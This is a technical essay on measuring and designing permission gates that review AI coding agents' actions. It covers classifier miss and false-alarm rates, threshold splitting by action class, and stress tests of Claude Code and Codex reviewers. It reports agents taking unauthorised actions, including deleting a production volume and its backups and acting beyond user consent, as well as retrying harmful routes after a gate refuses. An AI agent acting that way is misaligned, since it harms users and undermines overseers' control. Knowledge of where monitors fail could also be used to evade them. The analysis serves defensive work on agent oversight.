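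Evidence missing from the input limits how well any classifier using that input can do. Suppose an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note outside the organisation. In another run, it emails a note that contains only public text. A gate that checks only the send action may give both emails the same score, and then it has to treat them alike.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, prove what this costs. Let *p* be the share of such cases that are harmful, and let *q* be the share that the gate allows to run. Since the gate can't tell the cases apart, *q* is the same for both kinds, and harm occurs in a share *pq* of all cases. To keep harm at or below a limit α that is smaller than *p*, the gate can allow at most α/*p* of the cases, so it has to stop at least

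1 − α/*p*

of the harmless ones. If 10% of the cases are harmful and the limit is 1%, the gate has to stop at least 90% of the harmless emails. Choosing a different threshold cannot avoid this, and neither can a more powerful model that gives both emails the same score.

The remedy is to use evidence that differs between the two cases. Yu and colleagues' gate traces whether private data has reached the outgoing message and passes only the relevant records to a simple scorer. They tested it on two sets of constructed cases, and all the versions they compared stopped every leak. The tracing version also let harmless work through in both sets. A version that received only the current action did so in one set, and a version that received the whole history did so only in part of the other. When the researchers removed both the record of where data came from and the exact text being sent, but kept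 the same thresholds, harm rose to the same level as with no gate.

Tracing made less difference on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads. The same number of randomly chosen records worked almost as well as the relevant ones, so the benefit came mainly from giving the scorer less to read. Anthropic's classifier similarly did better without the agent's messages.

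### Whether the user agreed

A classifier can look up whether a repository is public, but it often can't look up whether the user agreed to an action. Most of the misses Anthropic examined were mistakes about consent. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission for a force push. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that helped more than it hurt.

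Past decisions therefore helped in the data-sharing study but misled the classifier here. Someone who usually shares a delivery address with shops will probably do so again, so their history is good evidence of what they prefer. But letting an agent delete one branch doesn't mean agreeing to the deletion of another, however similar the commands are. For a serious action, the missing evidence may be something only the user knows, in which case the gate has to ask them or refuse the action.

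People may disagree about what counts as harmful even when they have all the evidence, as Turan's simulated reviewers did over a set of 125 actions. OpenAI's figures reflect a similar disagreement. Its reviewer refused 99.3% of synthetic attacks that used planted instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering, the figure dropped to 90.2%. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because they were not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. Retraining the reviewer to refuse those cases would improve its test score but also make it block more actions that its developers consider acceptable.

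### Why published error rates are hard to compare

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published miss rates range from under 1% to 17%, but they come from very different tests.

| Company and month (2026) | Harmful cases in the test | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Anthropic, March | Synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August | Synthetic attacks designed to find weaknesses | 7% |
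| Anthropic, August | Clearly dangerous commands, also shown to paid testers | 11% |
| OpenAI, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, April | Synthetic attacks using planted instructions, three categories | 0.7% |
| OpenAI, April | Whole runs from a monitoring test | 3.9% |

The choice of cases can matter more than the classifier. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% for auto mode in a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios. Synthetic cases can also be too easy or too hard. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate on real work, because Apollo's attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

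In OpenAI's test of whole runs, the reviewer succeeds if it would refuse at least one action in the run. If a run contains three harmful actions and the reviewer catches each one independently 66% of the time, it will catch at least one of them in 96% of runs. That reviewer would match OpenAI's result while missing about a third of harmful actions.

False alarm rates have the same problem. OpenAI's reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests that reached it, but only 0.07% of all actions, because most actions stay inside the sandbox and need no review. Anthropic's 0.4% is about half of OpenAI's first figure and nearly six times the second. The 0.4% covers real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and Anthropic does not say how many of those calls its simpler rules would have allowed without the classifier. OpenAI also treats the user's approval as correct, so a refusal would count as a false alarm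 even if the user had carelessly approved a harmful request.

Block rates are higher per session than per action. The payroll company Gusto told Anthropic that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions include a block. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session in which the classifier reviews 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block. The same classifier could therefore produce both figures, though some of Gusto's blocks were presumably correct.

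A low share of harmful actions can hide serious failures. If an agent leaks a password once in 100 actions, only 1% of its actions are harmful, but the password is still exposed. Yu and colleagues set one gate's threshold to limit the share of harmful actions in each run. The gate kept that share within the limit, but at three of the four limits they report, as many runs caused harm as with no gate.

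Some results measure the agent and the reviewer together. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex with planted instructions in 72 scenarios, each repeated 10 times. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automatic reviewer. Without a reviewer, only about two of 2,160 attacks (0.09%) succeeded against the same Claude models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the success rate without a reviewer was 19.03%, so Codex's reviewer stopped roughly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and did not use either company's own browser tools. OpenAI updated its reviewer after the test.

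Newer agents may also attempt fewer harmful actions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks. If an agent attempts half as many harmful actions and its reviewer still misses 17% of them, harm falls as much as it would if the miss rate dropped to 8.5%. The remaining harmful actions may be harder to catch, though, so a miss rate measured with one agent may not hold for its successor. OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because policies, graders and test data change.

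### Harm after a refusal

Most published miss rates exclude anything the agent does after the gate refuses an action, although it may go on to cause harm in another way. The *agent-risk* study of October 2026 measured how much this matters. Its agent ran commands in a sandbox, and a run counted as harmful if the agent broke the sandbox's policy. Without a gate, 34% of runs were harmful. The table compares two thresholds.

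| | Milder threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the gate blocks something | 14% | 41% |
| Harmful runs if every refusal ended the run | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Harmful runs when the agent could retry | 28.8% | 16.5% |

If each refusal had ended the run, the stricter threshold would have prevented 71% of harmful runs. In live tests, where the agent could retry, it prevented 52%. For the milder threshold, the figures were 29% and 16%. The scores and thresholds were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the agent did after a refusal.

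*agent-risk* also found that logs have to record when harm occurred. On 300 test runs with a gate that ended the run at its first block, the paper could certify that at most 6.4% of runs would be harmful if the logs recorded harm at each step. If they recorded only whether a run was harmful, it could guarantee no better than 15.9%, because such logs don't show whether the harm came before or after the gate would have stopped the run.

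## When does splitting action classes beat improving the classifier?

In the worked example, splitting the action classes reduces loss more than improving the classifier does. With one threshold for both recoverable and irreversible actions, the total loss from needless prompts and missed harm is at least 594 per 1,000 actions. This minimum falls to about 304 if the developer keeps the shared threshold but improves the classifier, raising the separation between harmless and harmful scores from 2 standard deviations to 3. It falls to about 136 if the developer keeps the old classifier and gives each class its own threshold.

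| Gate | Needless prompts | Recoverable misses | Irreversible misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation 2, shared threshold | 315 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 594 |
| Separation 3, shared threshold | 155 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 304 |
| Separation 2, separate thresholds | 70 | 5.0 | 0.016 | 136 |
| Separation 3.93, shared threshold | 70 | 0.05 | 0.066 | 136 |
| Separation 3, separate thresholds | 34 | 2.1 | 0.012 | 66 |

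Raising a classifier's separation from 2 to 3 is a big improvement. At a 1% false alarm rate, it cuts the miss rate from 63% to 25%. By the earlier estimates, Anthropic's second review of flagged actions added about 0.7 to the separation, and giving its classifier more context added about 0.3.

A gate with a shared threshold needs a separation of almost 4 to match the split gate overall. At that separation, it raises as many needless prompts as the split gate and misses hardly any harmful recoverable actions, but it still lets through four times as many harmful irreversible ones.

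The two changes also work well together. Once the developer has split the threshold, the better classifier halves the remaining cost.

### When a better classifier helps more

Now suppose all 1,000 actions are of one kind, 1% are harmful, and each miss adds a loss of 100. With a separation of 2, the best threshold gives a total loss of about 316. Splitting these actions by weekday or project doesn't reduce that loss if the parts have the same score distributions, base rate and harm, because they then have the same best threshold. Raising the separation to 3 reduces the loss to about 133.

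What matters is how far apart the classes' best thresholds are. Let *d* be the separation, which we assume is the same in both classes. For each class, let μ be the average harmless score, *o* the odds that an action is harmful before the gate scores it, and *L* the harm from a miss. Each additional point of score multiplies the odds by *e*^*d*, so under the earlier rule the best thresholds differ by

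(μ₁ − μ₂) + ln(*o*₂*L*₂ / *o*₁*L*₁) / *d*.

For the worked example, this gives 1 + ln(100)/2, the 3.3 points found earlier. If the gap is zero, splitting gains nothing. A better classifier makes each point of score stronger evidence, which shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged.

The next table shows the lowest cost for several versions of the example. In versions where all misses are equally harmful, each miss costs 100. In the others, a recoverable miss costs 10 and an irreversible one costs 1,000.

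| How irreversible actions differ from recoverable ones | Change nothing | Split only | Better classifier only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 316 | 316 | 133 | 133 |
| Scores one point lower | 335 | 316 | 150 | 133 |
| 100 times the harm | 329 | 136 | 139 | 66 |
| 100 times the harm, scores one point lower | 594 | 136 | 304 | 66 |
| 100 times the harm, scores one point higher | 185 | 136 | 73 | 66 |

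A one-point difference in scores does little damage by itself here, partly because only a tenth of the actions are irreversible. A hundredfold difference in harm makes splitting about as valuable as the better classifier. Splitting is clearly better when the more harmful class also gets lower scores, as when a gate gives `rm -rf` a high risk score but an ordinary-looking upload a low one. If the more harmful class gets higher scores, the shared threshold is already stricter for it, and the developer should improve the classifier first.

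### When a class contains both kinds of action

Separate thresholds can't help much if harmful and harmless actions in the same class get similar scores. This can happen with payments, where the same tool can pay the right person or the wrong one. Ahad and colleagues found that unauthorised actions looked more like attacks overall in their 24 matched cases. But the score moved farther on average when they changed only where a required value came from, keeping the action authorised, than when they made the action unauthorised. A separate threshold for payments would have the same problem.

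Better information may improve a classifier more than a stronger model would. Yang and colleagues retested three coding products on actions they had already judged, after adding one sentence to each user request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. Miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%. The products also blocked fewer authorised actions, although the change for Codex was not quite statistically significant.

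Across ten model settings in a common test, misses fell from 58% to 9% and false alarms from 25% to 9%. If the scores form bell curves, the separation between the curves rose from about 0.5 to 2.7, a much larger gain than in the worked example. Adding the output of the agent's tools reduced misses further, to 2%. This mattered most for cancelling jobs, because the cancel command contains only a job number and the owner's name appears in an earlier query.

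The sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would leave things out, and Yang and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken statements.

In one case, switching to a stronger model cut Claude Code's misses from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused all 197 requests for a second review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, mistaken blocks rose from 23 to 134.

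Codex's reviewer also approves some actions despite rating their authorisation as low. It rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. After the researchers added the scope sentences, it gave 76 of 84 unauthorised actions a low authorisation rating. It blocked all 46 of these that it also rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the harm seemed small or reversible. A separate rule blocking actions that the user has clearly ruled out would have stopped those 16 actions.

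### Too few harmful examples in each class

Splitting also leaves fewer examples for setting and testing each threshold. Catching all of about 60 harmful test actions shows only that the miss rate is probably below 5%. For *n* actions with no misses, this upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. If the 60 actions are divided evenly among six classes, the bound for each class rises to about 26% (the 3/*n* approximation gives 30%).

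Real examples of dangerous actions are scarce because someone has to notice each one in a real session and label it. Anthropic says this is why its set contains only 52 examples. Splitting them evenly among four classes would leave 13 in each.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of dealing with this shortage in image classifiers that choose among 100 to 1,000 labels. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold so that a chosen share of new cases, such as 90%, falls on the correct side. With a 90% target on the ImageNet dataset, a single threshold for all labels put 89.8% of cases on the correct side overall, but 99.2% of flamingos and only 50.8% of water jugs.

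They compared this pooled threshold with one threshold per label and with a compromise, one threshold per group of labels with similar scores. The table shows how many percentage points the ImageNet labels were from the 90% target on average.

| Examples per label | Pooled threshold | Threshold per group | Threshold per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
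| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

With only 10 examples per label, separate thresholds were less accurate than the pooled one and far too cautious. The method returns a list of possible labels for each image, and the average list had 354 labels with separate thresholds, compared with about 2 with the pooled threshold. A gate that cautious would stop nearly every action.

To guarantee a miss rate of at most α, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 harmful examples in a class, which is 9 for a 10% limit, 19 for 5% and 99 for 1%. With fewer, the only threshold that meets the guarantee is one that blocks every action in the class. Every model in Ray's experiment blocked everything at a 5% target because the method had only 17 or 18 of the 19 malicious examples it needed each time.

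Ding and colleagues suggest using one shared threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, and grouping similar classes when they have 20 to 75. They consider separate thresholds a good choice once even the rarest class has about 100 examples. These limits come from image data and vary with the type of score. A gate shouldn't group classes only because their scores look alike, since edits and uploads could have similar scores but very different consequences.

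Some of the benefit of splitting doesn't depend on harmful examples. A developer can estimate where a class's scores lie from its harmless actions, which are plentiful. About 100 of them are enough to estimate the average score to within 0.2 standard deviations, and an error of that size adds only about 2 to the split gate's expected loss in the worked example. The developer can then shift the class's threshold by as much as its average score has shifted, if it is reasonable to assume that harmful scores shift along with harmless ones. The developer has to estimate the difference in harm between classes from judgment or incident records anyway.

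### Rules that overlap or go out of date

A gate with many rules can raise many false alarms even if each rule is accurate. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested a gate that checks every action against 23 rules, such as one for permanent deletion and one for reading passwords. With one-sentence rules, the model Jev 1.14 had a false alarm rate of 2.49% per rule, but at least one rule fired on 30.6% of 252 harmless actions.

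Adding examples of what falls inside and outside each rule cut these interruptions to 4.8% and raised the share of hazards the model detected from 89.3% to 98.2%. The test cases were synthetic, and the models that labelled them followed the fuller definitions, which may exaggerate the gain. Beno works for Agent Approve, the company that built the gate. The gate can also avoid overlap by putting each action in exactly one class and applying only that class's rule.

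Someone has to keep the classes up to date. According to Huang and Zhou, a gate blocks safe actions when its classes are too broad, but classes that are too narrow are a burden to maintain. In Claude Code, administrators list the repositories, storage buckets and domains that their organisation trusts. Anthropic says this stops the classifier from blocking routine internal work, but administrators may have to add an entry for each new service.

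Users' own rules tend to grow too. Anthropic reports that in June 2026, the share of active command-line users who had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The company Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of approved commands.

Fixed rules have an advantage over a classifier because they can keep working after a user turns it off. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

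### Actions in the wrong class

Splitting relies on the gate putting each action in the right class. If the split gate in the worked example treats an irreversible action as recoverable, it applies a threshold of 3.15 instead of −0.16, and a harmful action gets through 87% of the time instead of 1.6%. Each percentage point of irreversible actions in the wrong class adds about 8 to the total cost. When 21% of them are in the wrong class, splitting is no better than using the improved classifier with a shared threshold, and at 57% it is no better than changing nothing.

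Mistakes in the other direction waste attention. If the gate treats a tenth of recoverable actions as irreversible, needless prompts roughly double, from 70 to 147.

The best classes therefore depend on facts that a gate can check without a model's judgment, such as whether a command uses the network or which account it runs under. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes twelve classes, ordered mainly by reversibility, and points out that a bank can check which classes an agent has access to with the permission and change-control systems it already runs. But agents working together can do things that none of them could do alone, such as when one retrieves data and another sends it. A gate that classifies each step separately can miss the combined action.

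### A stress test with both problems

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode in April 2026 on the 128 tasks that Yang and colleagues later used. The tasks used deliberately ambiguous requests, such as one to clean up "my stale job" when similar jobs belonged to other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 went beyond what the user had authorised.

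Auto mode let 115 of the 142 run, a miss rate of 81%. One reason was that 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%) belonged to a class the gate exempts from the classifier because its actions are normally routine and easy to reverse.

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt from the classifier | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| Judged by the classifier | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
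| All | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The exemption put some consequential actions in a class meant for harmless ones. But the classifier also did badly on the actions it judged, blocking 30% of unauthorised actions and 32% of authorised ones.

Fixing only one of these problems would have left many misses. If the classifier had judged the exempt actions too, with the same error rates, the overall miss rate would have fallen only to about 70%, and the gate would have blocked about 13 more authorised actions. If the exemption had stayed but the classifier had missed only 17% of the unauthorised actions it judged (the miss rate Anthropic found for real overeager actions), the overall miss rate would have been about 47%.

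Auto mode was stricter in high-impact environments, such as production systems. It blocked 25% of unauthorised actions there, compared with 12% in low-impact environments, but it also blocked 35% of authorised actions, compared with 9%. Being stricter with the more serious class achieved little because auto mode couldn't tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones. These figures include the exempt actions.

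The 81% is not an estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues built the tasks to be hard and put permitted and forbidden targets close together. They used one agent model and ran each task once. A language model labelled the actions, and a human who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

The product has also changed since April. In the November rerun by Yang and colleagues, the classifier missed 13 of the 24 unauthorised actions that reached it (54%). The agent, the classifier's model and the labelling method were all different, so the two rates don't show how much the classifier improved.

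### Making mistakes less harmful

A developer can also reduce the damage from a missed action, for example by having the gate hold uploads for ten minutes so that the developer can cancel them, or by giving the agent passwords that work only on a test server. This lowers *L* in the earlier formula.

| Harm from an irreversible miss | Best shared threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 594 | 136 |
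| 100 | 149 | 96 |
| 10 | 73 | 72 |

Cutting the harm from irreversible misses tenfold reduces the overall loss almost as much as splitting does. Cutting it a hundredfold makes these misses no worse than recoverable ones, and splitting then gains almost nothing.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes a gate that replaces some risky actions with weaker versions. The agent can list the changes it would have made to a file instead of making them, or prepare a draft for a person to approve instead of acting immediately. The user still gets something useful, and a mistaken stop is less disruptive than a plain refusal.

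Limiting what an agent can access helps contain harm that the gate misses. Huang and Zhou recommend several layers, including a sandbox, network restrictions, and caps on spending and on how often the agent can call a service. But tighter limits make the agent less useful. Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring and tasks that need the network can break the isolation.

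An undo function helps only if the agent can't destroy it. Beno cites an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production storage volume and all its backups in nine seconds. Leaked data can't be recalled either, although replacing a stolen password limits what a thief can do with it.

Clearer instructions can prevent harmful attempts. When Yang and colleagues gave the scope sentences to the agents at the start of each task, the agents attempted no unauthorised actions in 384 runs. They also got more work done, with Claude Code reaching the correct final state in 94% of tasks instead of 25%. But real users would rarely state the limits so completely.

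### How a team can find out which change it needs

A team can sample logged actions from each class and label them by comparing what the user asked for with what each action did. It can then plot a ROC curve for each class and mark where the current threshold falls. In the worked example, both classes have the same curve, but at the best shared threshold the gate catches 95% of harmful recoverable actions with a 34% false alarm rate, and only 73% of harmful irreversible ones with an 8% false alarm rate. If the curves are good but the shared threshold falls at such different points on them, splitting is probably the better fix. If the curve for a serious class is close to the diagonal, where the gate does no better than chance, the classifier needs better evidence.

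The team then adds up the prompts and harm for each class. To grade harm, it could adapt a scale that Anthropic used for real sessions, which runs from 0 for a reversible change in the local workspace, through 7 for harm such as deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for irreversible damage to the whole company. The team still has to decide how many needless prompts each grade is worth, because a 10 may be thousands of times as bad as a 7.

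In the worked example, needless prompts about recoverable actions account for 307 of the total cost of 594, and missed irreversible actions account for 274. Moving the shared threshold reduces one and increases the other, which is another sign that the team should split it.

The team can test the gate and the reviewer by planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, but in every class. It should also run the same commands through the gate separately to see which ones would have reached the reviewer. The test should include harmless requests too, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything would look perfect. If the team plants thirty commands in a class and none is missed, the miss rate for that class is probably below 10%.

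The team can then use the recorded scores to estimate the total loss under each change. It should choose thresholds on one part of the data and measure the loss on another. Otherwise splitting will always look at least as good as a shared threshold, because separate thresholds can fit chance patterns in the sample. The team should also count cases where the classifier gave no answer. Doing so would have shown that the apparent improvement from Claude Code's stronger model was misleading.

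The team should also test the most promising change in live sessions before adopting it, because agents can retry after a refusal. Ray proves that logs from an agent running without a gate are not always enough to determine how the gate would perform.

| What the team finds | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Good curves in every class, but very different miss rates or harm | Separate thresholds |
| A poor curve in a class with serious harm | Better evidence, such as the user's limits or the target's owner |
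| Consequential actions in an exempt class | Narrower class definitions |
| The gate stops planted commands, but people approve them | Refusal or an automatic reviewer |
| Serious harm remains at any threshold people can tolerate | Limits on reach, or an undo function |
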